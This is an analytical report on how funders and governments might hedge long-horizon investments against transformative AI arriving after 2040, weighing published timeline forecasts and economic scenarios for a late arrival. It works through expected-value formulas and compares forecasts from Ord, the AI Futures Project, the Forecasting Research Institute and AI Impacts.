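# Hedging cause portfolios against the possibility that transformative AI arrives late

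## What hedging against late AI means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows what year it will arrive, and a person's "timeline" is the set of probabilities they give to the possible years. Hedging against late AI means continuing to fund some things that are valuable mainly if transformative AI arrives after 2040, or not at all this century, even while expecting it sooner.

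The relevant investments are long-horizon ones, meaning spending whose main benefits come ten or more years after someone commits the money. A metro line, a pension reform, a child's schooling and a cut in carbon emissions all qualify. A malaria net doesn't, because it wears out after about three years and so will have provided its protection before AI arrives, unless AI arrives almost at once.

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay about planning under uncertainty, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold for transformative AI at changes such as half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. He sets it that high because plans that come to fruition after that point will probably be seriously disrupted, which is why the arrival date matters even to a metro line.

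The argument for dropping long-horizon investments starts from there, and it does not require certainty about the date. Suppose there is an even chance that AI arrives within ten years. A railway that opens in year twelve then has at least an even chance of opening into a world where AI has made everyone so rich that the railway hardly matters, killed the people who would have used it, or moved the jobs elsewhere. The same money could buy something that pays off this year, or help make the arrival itself go well, which would affect everything afterwards. The case against investing is stronger at longer horizons. If AI would make a technology worthless, and the technology needs thirty years to pay off, anyone whose median arrival date is twenty years away has to discount its value by more than half.

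Funders have begun to reason this way. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, writes as a grantmaker in meat substitutes who sees at least a 50 percent chance of arrival within one to six years, and who thinks colleagues outside AI are not acting as if they believed anything of the kind. A much larger funder has already moved a little. The announcement Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lists the prospect of transformative AI as a secondary reason for spending faster on global health. If AI goes safely it could make the world so much richer that later giving does less good. (The main reason was an expected rise in future funding.)

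### Undercut or outweighed

The railway argument conflates two claims. The first is that AI undercuts other work, so the railway loses its value. The second is that AI outweighs other work, so money spent on AI does more good even though the railway keeps its value. Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, wrote an essay against the first claim. They had mostly heard it in a strong form, that work outside AI is useless or nearly so. They found three versions of the claim.

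Clatterbuck and her co-author question the optimistic scenario in which a superintelligent AI with good aims cures malaria and ends factory farming, making today's work on either a waste. Delivering a remedy requires factories, energy supplies, laws and political will, which intelligence alone may not provide. HIV is their best evidence. Excellent drugs exist, but political change in the United States has taken away much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them, which is estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Unlike malaria, factory farming also has defenders who will have AI, and the meat industry can use it to make factory farms more profitable.

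When a reader suggested that AI-designed factories for cultured meat might take only a couple of years to build, one of the two conceded that construction was a weak obstacle. The remaining obstacles were whether people would eat the meat and whether the law would let them. The reply is therefore convincing for problems with a political or cultural core, but much less so for mainly technical ones. Even there, AI may make some slow work more valuable. In a 2026 call for proposals, Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, considers what happens if AI compresses decades of biomedical progress into a few years. The bottleneck would move from discovery to approval and distribution, making it important to have clinical-trial sites and capable regulators in poor countries, which take a long time to build.

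The pessimistic argument that nothing else counts because AI will probably kill everyone depends mostly on how likely that catastrophe is. If the chance is 10 percent, the figure Ord once gave for the coming century, other work is still worth doing in the remaining 90 percent of cases. Nuclear war would also make most projects pointless, but few people conclude that they should stop everything except preventing it. This reasoning seems right only up to a point, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent can accept it and still see little point in most long-term spending.

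The remaining version is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that any plan made now will be obsolete, so it is sensible to save money and wait. The American columnist Matthew Yglesias describes a small example of this problem in *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* (February 2026). He had an idea for an article on schools, arguing that able people may go back into teaching if AI pushes down white-collar pay. But that shift would take years, and AI would keep advancing meanwhile. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, quotes his complaint that medium-run policy debates in general "collapse into arguments about the future trajectory of A.I."

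Clatterbuck and her co-author reply to this that a person with no idea whether AI will help or harm their plans has no reason to change course, since the two chances cancel out. I think this is the weakest of their replies, because people chose their plans to fit the present world, and a shock is more likely to worsen that fit than improve it. One of the essay's readers similarly said that a project that looked excellent before anyone thought about AI will not usually look better afterwards. Their other reply is stronger. A field that stops work loses its experts, so nobody is left to act once the effects of AI become clear.

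All three versions also treat the arrival of AI as a single event that everything must pass through, but it may be a long and patchy process. The essay cites Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional arms continued to matter. One failed prediction about a different technology is weak evidence, but it counts against assigning the single-event view a probability near 1.

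Several readers thought the essay had answered the wrong argument. They said the main case for AI work was always that it matters more, and that a project can keep its full value after AI arrives and still be a poor use of money. One added that if AI removes 50 to 90 percent of the expected value of other causes, rather than all of it, that is still enough to move a lot of money. A commenter on Conrad's post raised the same objection, finding it odd to accept very short timelines and then stay a grantmaker in another field. Conrad more or less agreed, and said the advice was for people who had already decided not to switch.

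The objection is correct about money that can go to any cause, and the essay does not answer it, acknowledging that comparing whole causes was too big a job. But much funding is restricted. A transport ministry choosing between a railway and a bus fleet cannot fund AI safety research instead, and Coefficient Giving describes its decision as how fast to spend a fixed budget for global health. Whether one cause outweighs another determines how big each budget should be, but choices within a fixed budget depend on how much AI reduces the value of each option relative to the others.

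### Weighting a project by arrival dates

How far AI undercuts a project is something one can calculate, given two inputs. The first is the probability that AI has arrived by each future year. The second is the project's retained value, written r: the fraction of its yearly benefit that survives once AI is here, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (unaffected). If the project would yield a benefit b(t) in year t without AI, then

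Expected value = sum over all years t of b(t) × [P(no arrival by t) + r × P(arrival by t)]

Ord's Forethought essay contains the simplest case. A book takes about five years to have any influence, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. If the book is useless once transformative AI arrives, r is 0 and it keeps 80 percent of the value he would otherwise have given it. He had assumed a much larger loss when he decided there was no time to write another book.

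Valuing a longer project requires the whole sum. For example, a hypothetical project yields 1 unit of benefit a year from 2032 to 2061, or 30 units in all, and AI could arrive in 2030 (50 percent chance), 2040 (30 percent) or 2060 (20 percent).

| Arrival date | Probability | Value if r = 0 | Value if r = 0.5 | Value if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 2040 | 30% | 8 | 19 | 30 |
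| 2060 | 20% | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Expected value | | 8.0 | 19.0 | 30.0 |
| Share from the 2060 world | | 70% | 31% | 20% |

With r at 0, arrival in 2030 leaves the project no years of benefit, arrival in 2040 leaves eight (2032 to 2039), and arrival in 2060 leaves twenty-eight. Weighted by probability, these come to 0 + 2.4 + 5.6 = 8.0 units. The 2060 scenario supplies 70 percent of that total, although its probability is only 20 percent. If half of each year's benefit survives after arrival, the expected value more than doubles, to 19.0, and the 2060 scenario's share drops to about 31 percent.

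So retained value determines both how heavily to discount the project and how much its case depends on AI arriving late. For a planner who thinks AI will make railways worthless, any railway is almost purely a bet on late arrival, while a planner who expects people to keep riding trains afterwards doesn't need a strong view about the date. The effect is steepest when r is near zero. At r = 0.1, the project is worth 10.2 units and the late world's share has already fallen to 55 percent.

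The same figures help assess the reader's discount of 50 to 90 percent. That reader supposed, for illustration, that work against factory farming keeps 30 percent of its value in a world transformed by AI. With r = 0.3, the project in the example is worth 14.6 units out of 30, a discount of about half, because the years before arrival still count in full. With these dates, even a project that becomes worthless after arrival loses only 73 percent of its value. A 90 percent discount would require earlier arrival dates or a project whose benefits start later.

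Clatterbuck refused to replace the rule that AI makes other work useless with a milder rule that AI halves its value. AI might make some problems worse or raise the stakes of present decisions. Today's work would then be worth more than before, and r in the formula would be above 1. I find this a convincing reason to estimate r separately for each project, but not to expect a high r on average.

Some charity evaluators have used a crude form of the formula in their discount rates for years. In 2022 GiveWell, which recommends global health charities by cost-effectiveness, discounted future benefits by 4 percent a year, including 1.4 percentage points for upheavals that might prevent them. OscarD (2022) argued in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* that 1.4 was far too low. If the yearly risk is constant, an even chance of transformative AI arriving within eighteen years means a risk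 of 3.8 percent a year, since 0.962^18 is about one half. Raising the total rate to 7 percent to allow for this would have cut the estimated value of deworming charities, which treat children for parasitic worms, by 45 to 46 percent.

However, adding the whole chance of arrival to a discount rate implicitly sets r to 0, which assumes that a benefit loses all its value if AI arrives first. If r is 0.5, a benefit eighteen years away keeps 75 percent of its weight instead of the 50 percent that the discount rate leaves, and no benefit, however distant, falls below half. Commenters argued that AI might take years to change much in the poorest countries, and that a child whose life a charity saves today might live longer and better because of AI, so saving that life could be worth more than the standard estimate. OscarD accepted that a slow spread of AI would weaken the conclusion.

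### Hedges, bets and expected value

A funder who follows the formula buys whatever has the highest expected value. Sometimes that will be a long-horizon project, even though hedging is not part of the formula. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend money on making AI go better, describes a method of this kind. The funder considers both the probability of each arrival scenario and its leverage, meaning the good that a given effort does if that scenario is the true one.

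Betting on when transformative AI will arrive means picking one date, usually the most likely, and spending as if it were certain. A hedge is spending kept because it would be useful if one's main expectation about the date turned out to be wrong, and it can lower the portfolio's expected value.

Suppose a rival to the invented project costs the same and yields 10 units before 2030, whatever AI does later. With r at 0 the long project is worth 8, so a funder who maximises expected value puts everything into the quick one (assuming the second million does as much good as the first). A hedger might still put a fifth of the budget into the long project, which lowers the expected total from 10 to 9.6 but raises the total in the 2060 world from 10 to 13.6. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far the hedger trusts the probabilities. Someone who doesn't trust them much can use a rule such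 as minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. But if r is above about 0.09, the long project has the higher expected value and there is no need to hedge. A fair amount of the spending that people defend as a hedge against late AI may simply be a good investment for this reason, because trains, schools and healthy children would still be worth something after transformative AI arrives.

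Whether a purchase is a hedge also depends on what the buyer already holds. In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, since they mostly plan as though AI were not coming. He suspects that people who work on AI risk have the opposite problem and may have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. Funding a research field that needs fifteen years to mature is a hedge for them, while a ministry that already bases its entire budget on 2050 looking like today would only add to its existing bet by building another railway.

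## How likely a late arrival is, according to current forecasts

The 20 percent chance of a 2060 arrival in the last section's worked example was invented. Taken at face value, published forecasts of the chance of a late arrival (after 2040, or not at all this century) range from under 10 percent to about 80 percent. The forecasters disagree partly about AI and partly about which event they are dating, and several of them sharply revised their forecasts in November 2026.

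### An early peak and a long tail

In most forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, the probability rises quickly to a peak a few years from now, then falls slowly over decades.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is a good example. He is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. His median forecast was already later than 2027 when he and his co-authors wrote it, though many news outlets treated 2027 as his prediction. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 80 percent interval, with a 10 percent chance on either side, ran from 2027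 to after 2050.

The mean is later still. Ord splits the same forecast by American presidential term: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for everything later. If arrivals during those three terms come near the middle of each term, and the remaining 24 percent come in 2060 on average, the mean is about 2038. If the later arrivals come in 2080 on average, the mean moves to about 2042, while the median stays at 2030. A forecast that includes some chance of AI never arriving has no mean date.

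Forecasts have this shape partly because arrival can't happen earlier than today, whereas a delay can be any length. The other reason is that AI companies have been adding computing power and researchers very quickly, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), expect growth in both to slow. Progress would then slow too, unless AI does enough of the research to make up for it. Arrival is therefore unusually likely in the next few years, but if it doesn't happen by then, the wait could be long.

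A funder considering a thirty-year project needs to know how likely AI is to arrive late, which a median forecast doesn't show. Kokotajlo's own figures at the time implied a 10 to 24 percent chance that AI would arrive after 2040, but a funder who heard only the median, 2030, would probably drop the project.

### The expert panel

Among recent forecasts, the highest probability of a late arrival comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polls every month. The panel consists of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

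The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the likely year, assuming that this happens.

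The median expert put the probability at 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 gives rough unconditional probabilities of AGI: 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, and 60 percent by 2065, with a 20 percent chance of no AGI this century. By these estimates, the chance of a late arrival is close to 80 percent.

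That conversion is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists give 95, 80 and 60 percent for AGI this century, and 10, 60 and 25 percent for AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century. The median answers, 80 and 25 percent, multiply to 20 percent. But multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 9.5, 48 and 15 percent, with a median of 15 and an average of 24. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, describes a similar problem in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Setting every parameter of its model to the median can give a significantly different date from the median of all the simulations.

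The wording also makes the panel's dates later. Panellists forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists, so their dates include the time it takes to convince doubters.

Another question in the same round comes closer to transformative AI as this report defines it. Panellists forecast how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology like electricity, level 9 one like agriculture, and level 10 a change comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Agriculture surely changed the world on a civilisational scale, so both levels count as transformative. That puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at about 35 percent, leaving 65 percent for later or never. (This figure is an average and the AGI figures are medians, which may explain some of the difference.)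 Experts gave a further 35 percent to level 8, so if a change as big as electrification is enough, the same forecasts imply only a 30 percent chance of a late arrival.

### How far the definition moves the date

An older survey contains an even stranger gap, of 69 years, between the median forecasts for two similar milestones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked thousands of researchers about both in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the median was 2047 for AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2116 for full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

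An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to beat them at every occupation. Yet the answers AI Impacts received about tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) explains that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. AI Impacts asked only whether the machines could be built, though many respondents may have been thinking of deployment too. A more likely explanation for the gap is that people picture different things when they hear "task" and "occupation", and have no firm view of dates that far away.

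Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for AI being able to do every task also moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning the replies into a single curve also takes judgement, both in fitting a distribution to each person's few answers and in combining those distributions. The survey is decent evidence that researchers in 2023 took a late arrival seriously, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide whether to plan for 2060 or 2110.

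### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. This puts a little under half of the probability after 2040, and a tenth more than a century away.

Ord thinks almost everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, for two reasons. Well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many of those people also have wide distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord says mixing the three would give a reasonable forecast.

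This is a good argument against certainty, but it helps less with estimating the size of the tail, because the mixture depends on whose forecasts it includes. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, so including him guarantees a substantial late tail. A mixture of forecasts from people like Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would have almost none, since he said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly come no later than 2030. Ord also wrote before the autumn of 2026, when some of the people he cites moved their forecasts a long way in the same direction.

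### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. Most are for narrower milestones that should come before transformative AI. One is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. They now thought the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

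By August the medians were a little earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The three share a model, and their medians span just over two years. But their 90th-percentile dates are April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively, a spread of about forty years.

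The forecasts differ mostly because the forecasters trust the model to different degrees. An earlier model had put a similar milestone at December 2028. Lifland moved that date to 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he makes a smaller adjustment of the same kind and adds that a shortage of good training data may slow progress. Halstead's model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He found that too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent. On his numbers, there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that even automated coding comes after 2040.

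All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A funder needs the chance that AI actually arrives late, which is higher because governments or companies might slow it down on purpose. Suppose the chance of a late arrival is 10 percent at full speed, and the chance that people hold AI back until after 2040 is 15 percent. The overall chance is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or about 24 percent. Slow adoption would add more, because it would delay AI's effects without delaying its invention.

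In the table, the last column is a rough reading of each forecast.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Chance it comes after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Well over half |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI better at every task | 2047 | Over half |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | Late 2050s | About 80% |
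| Same experts | AI matters at least as much as agriculture | Not given | About 65% |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | A little under half |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10–24% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder, at full speed | January 2029 | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder, at full speed | November 2027 | Under 10% |

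### Whether recent surprises should shrink the tail

Every forecast in the table was made before the events of autumn 2026. The expert panel answered in the spring, before AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

Forecasters had a poor record even before that. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly. Todd had expected faster progress than most but still estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median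 date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked for predictions of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The one clear miss was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. An older study of the prediction site Metaculus, by a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

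That pattern is the best reason to move the peak of the forecast and leave its late tail mostly unchanged. The surprises came in work that is easy to check, like proofs and code. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports having expected AI to manage software tasks about four times longer when they are easy to check than when they are not. The ratio now seems to be around twenty. If transformative AI would arrive late because AI gets stuck on work that is hard to check, or because institutions are slow to use it, then an impressive proof is only weak evidence against a late arrival.

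The case for assigning a lower probability to a late arrival rests on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted an investigation inside Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI speeds up research in general, it also speeds up work on whatever obstacle was expected to cause the delay, so a problem that would have taken human researchers thirty years might take far less.

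Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas too, so in a simple model where experiments and labour matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out faster, so she guesses that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

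The AI Futures Project responded within days. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of its model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the team is urging companies and governments to bring one about.

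There are reasons not to fully accept the revised forecasts. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Cotra's point about easy ideas running out also supports a later arrival, because the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the forecasts, puts the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He worries that some people are overreacting, and says that a plan that fails if AI takes longer than 2027 is a bad plan.

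How much this evidence should lower the chance of a late arrival depends on how much likelier the evidence is if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. Suppose a planner initially considered early and late arrival equally likely. If the evidence is three times as likely when AI arrives early, the chance of a late arrival falls from 50 to 25 percent. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the chance falls to about 45 percent.

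The mathematics alone probably justifies a ratio near the lower figure, and the acceleration at Anthropic a higher one, because it bears directly on how soon AI could overcome the remaining obstacles. A combined ratio between two and four seems reasonable, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. It would reduce a 45 percent chance of a late arrival, which is close to Ord's figure, to between 17 and 29 percent, and the panel's 65 percent to between 32 and 48 percent. Starting from Kokotajlo's forecast would give a chance well below either range, but for most planners the 20 percent invented for the worked example looks, if anything, a little low.

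## What the world would look like if transformative AI came late

Transformative AI could arrive after 2040 because the technology stops improving, people are slow to use it, governments hold it back, or a war or financial crash interrupts the work. A railway or a pension reform does better in some of these worlds than in others, so the value of a hedge depends partly on why AI is late.

Even if transformative AI comes late, the world would still change over the next fifteen years. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five futures for policymakers to test their plans against, and scores each from 1 to 5 on how capable AI becomes. Even a score of 1 means that AI in 2030 is much more capable than it was in mid-2026. At that level, it writes nearly all code, handles many routine digital jobs as well as people do and helps to discover drugs, though it still struggles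 with open-ended work. A plan that needs offices and classrooms to stay as they were in 2020 will probably fail even if transformative AI never arrives.

### If technical progress stalls

In Slow Burn, one of the British scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028 as computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits and good data on specialised work remains scarce. AI adds very little to economic growth and displaces few workers outside junior jobs. By 2040, its economic effect could resemble that of the computers and networks that businesses adopted in the 1990s.

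Incomes would then depend mostly on the same things as before. Liu and McKibbin's *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* finds that existing projections generally agree that growth in world income per person will keep slowing, because populations are ageing, investment is weakening and technology is advancing more slowly. The loss compared with a modest success for AI might be small. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* models a "Disappointment" scenario that lowers G7 output by only 4 percent by 2060. But governments would have more pensioners to support and no AI windfall to pay for them.

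Most long-term investments do well in this world. Pension reform saves money that governments badly need, and a child who starts school now will look for work in an economy that still pays people to negotiate, plan and exercise judgement. Emissions cuts keep their full value because AI doesn't provide a cheap way to remove carbon. However, the data centres would still be there. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reports that forecasters have raised their projections of electricity use partly because of them, and that demand for coal has grown faster than expected.

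A stall could also end abruptly. The Government Office for Science suggests that developers may eventually find a new design that depends less on scale, and that a long quiet period would make institutions more likely to be caught off guard. By the time the stall ended, a railway that opened in 2035 would at least have carried passengers for years, while a research programme due to deliver its first results in 2050 might not have produced any.

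### If businesses are slow to use AI

AI could also become very capable without changing the economy much for decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and a later period of adaptation.

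The evidence on AI adoption is mixed. Individuals have taken up ChatGPT very quickly. Its weekly users grew from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many enterprises as struggling to adopt AI successfully, and the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment as uncertain.

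The effect on jobs is unclear too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it also fits a world in which businesses are about to catch up. One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that benchmarks can overstate usefulness and that human organisations slow diffusion, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how far AI could change human life. That objection is mainly about the eventual size of the change, while a hedger cares more about its timing. A better reason to doubt their account is that capable AI could help with its own adoption by rewriting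 old software or training staff, which an electric motor could not do.

More evidence of AI's capabilities won't settle the disagreement about long-run growth. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters, and found that they disagreed about growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

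In this world, incomes would rise gradually. Oxford Economics' central forecast is that AI will raise American productivity by about 3.5 percent over the next decade. Tax revenue could rise more slowly than output, because many governments tax wages but let companies deduct what they spend on automation. Electricity use would grow. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecasts that AI will use 7 percent of American electricity in 2030 and 12 percent in 2040 (as summarised in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Emissions could grow too, depending on where the power comes from, so clean generation and transmission lines would become more valuable.

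If transformative AI comes late, anything that removes an obstacle to adopting AI gains value, including retraining, good public records and regulators who can assess new products. Training for routine office work still loses value, because software that does such work already exists and firms will gradually install it.

### If governments hold AI back

Some official restriction is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. But delaying transformative AI until after 2040 would take much more than blocking one release, and the cost of maintaining the delay would grow every year.

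In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares a world that develops autonomous AI with one that keeps to AI that assists people. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would make sense only if the delay brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is 6 to 14 percent of today's GDP each year. Assistive AI would still raise output, so people would not be poorer than they are now, but a government that had borrowed in expectation of an AI boom would be in financial trouble.

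A slowdown on this scale would require governments to track chips, inspect data centres and verify that rivals were doing the same. States that managed this would probably also be better than today's states at enforcing a climate agreement or carrying out a thirty-year reform. This is speculative, but it suggests that emissions cuts and other projects that depend on lasting cooperation would have good prospects if governments delayed AI deliberately.

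The drawback is that the arrival date would be a political decision. A new government could lift the limits, and developers who had spent years accumulating chips and ideas might then advance very fast. This favours investments that produce benefits every year, like a bus network or a vaccination programme, over those that produce them only at the end.

### If war, a chip shortage or a crash interrupts development

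In a second British scenario, Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028 because international conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of computing power. Funding could also run short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If this spending doesn't produce enough revenue, companies may cut it sharply, and the computing power used for training would no longer grow fivefold each year.

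Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much delay this would cause. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI completes half the time. Developers raise it by using computing power to train bigger models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computing power. If computing power's growth rate halves, a time horizon that was doubling every seven months would double every fourteen.

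If spending follows OpenAI's projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it would under that trend.

Delays of four to seven years are too short to make AI late in the sense used here, unless it was already due in the mid-2030s. Suppose that transformative AI would arrive in four years at present growth rates. Delaying it until the end of 2040, fourteen years from now, would require growth in computing power to average under 29 percent of its present rate (4 ÷ 14). An ordinary market crash probably wouldn't slow growth that much, though the permanent loss of Taiwan's chip factories might. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more computing power. METR's October findings at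 Anthropic make that harder to believe, so the true delays may be shorter.

A crash might do only moderate damage to the rest of the economy. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028 that shrinks credit and business investment in Britain without causing a recession. War would be far worse, because incomes and tax revenue would fall while military spending rose, officials would have little time for pension reform, and countries cut off from imports would burn whatever fuel they had. The most exposed projects are those that need new money every year, such as a metro line, which is worth very little half-built. Finished infrastructure keeps most of its value if it survives.

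Shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful if transformative AI arrives early, according to Forethought's research note on leverage, because a longer wait makes a collapse in their price more likely. A philanthropist whose wealth is in those shares could therefore have the least money if AI arrives late, which is when long-horizon projects are worth the most. That is a reason to pay for some of those projects in advance, or to hold other assets.

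### Arrival in 2035 or 2045

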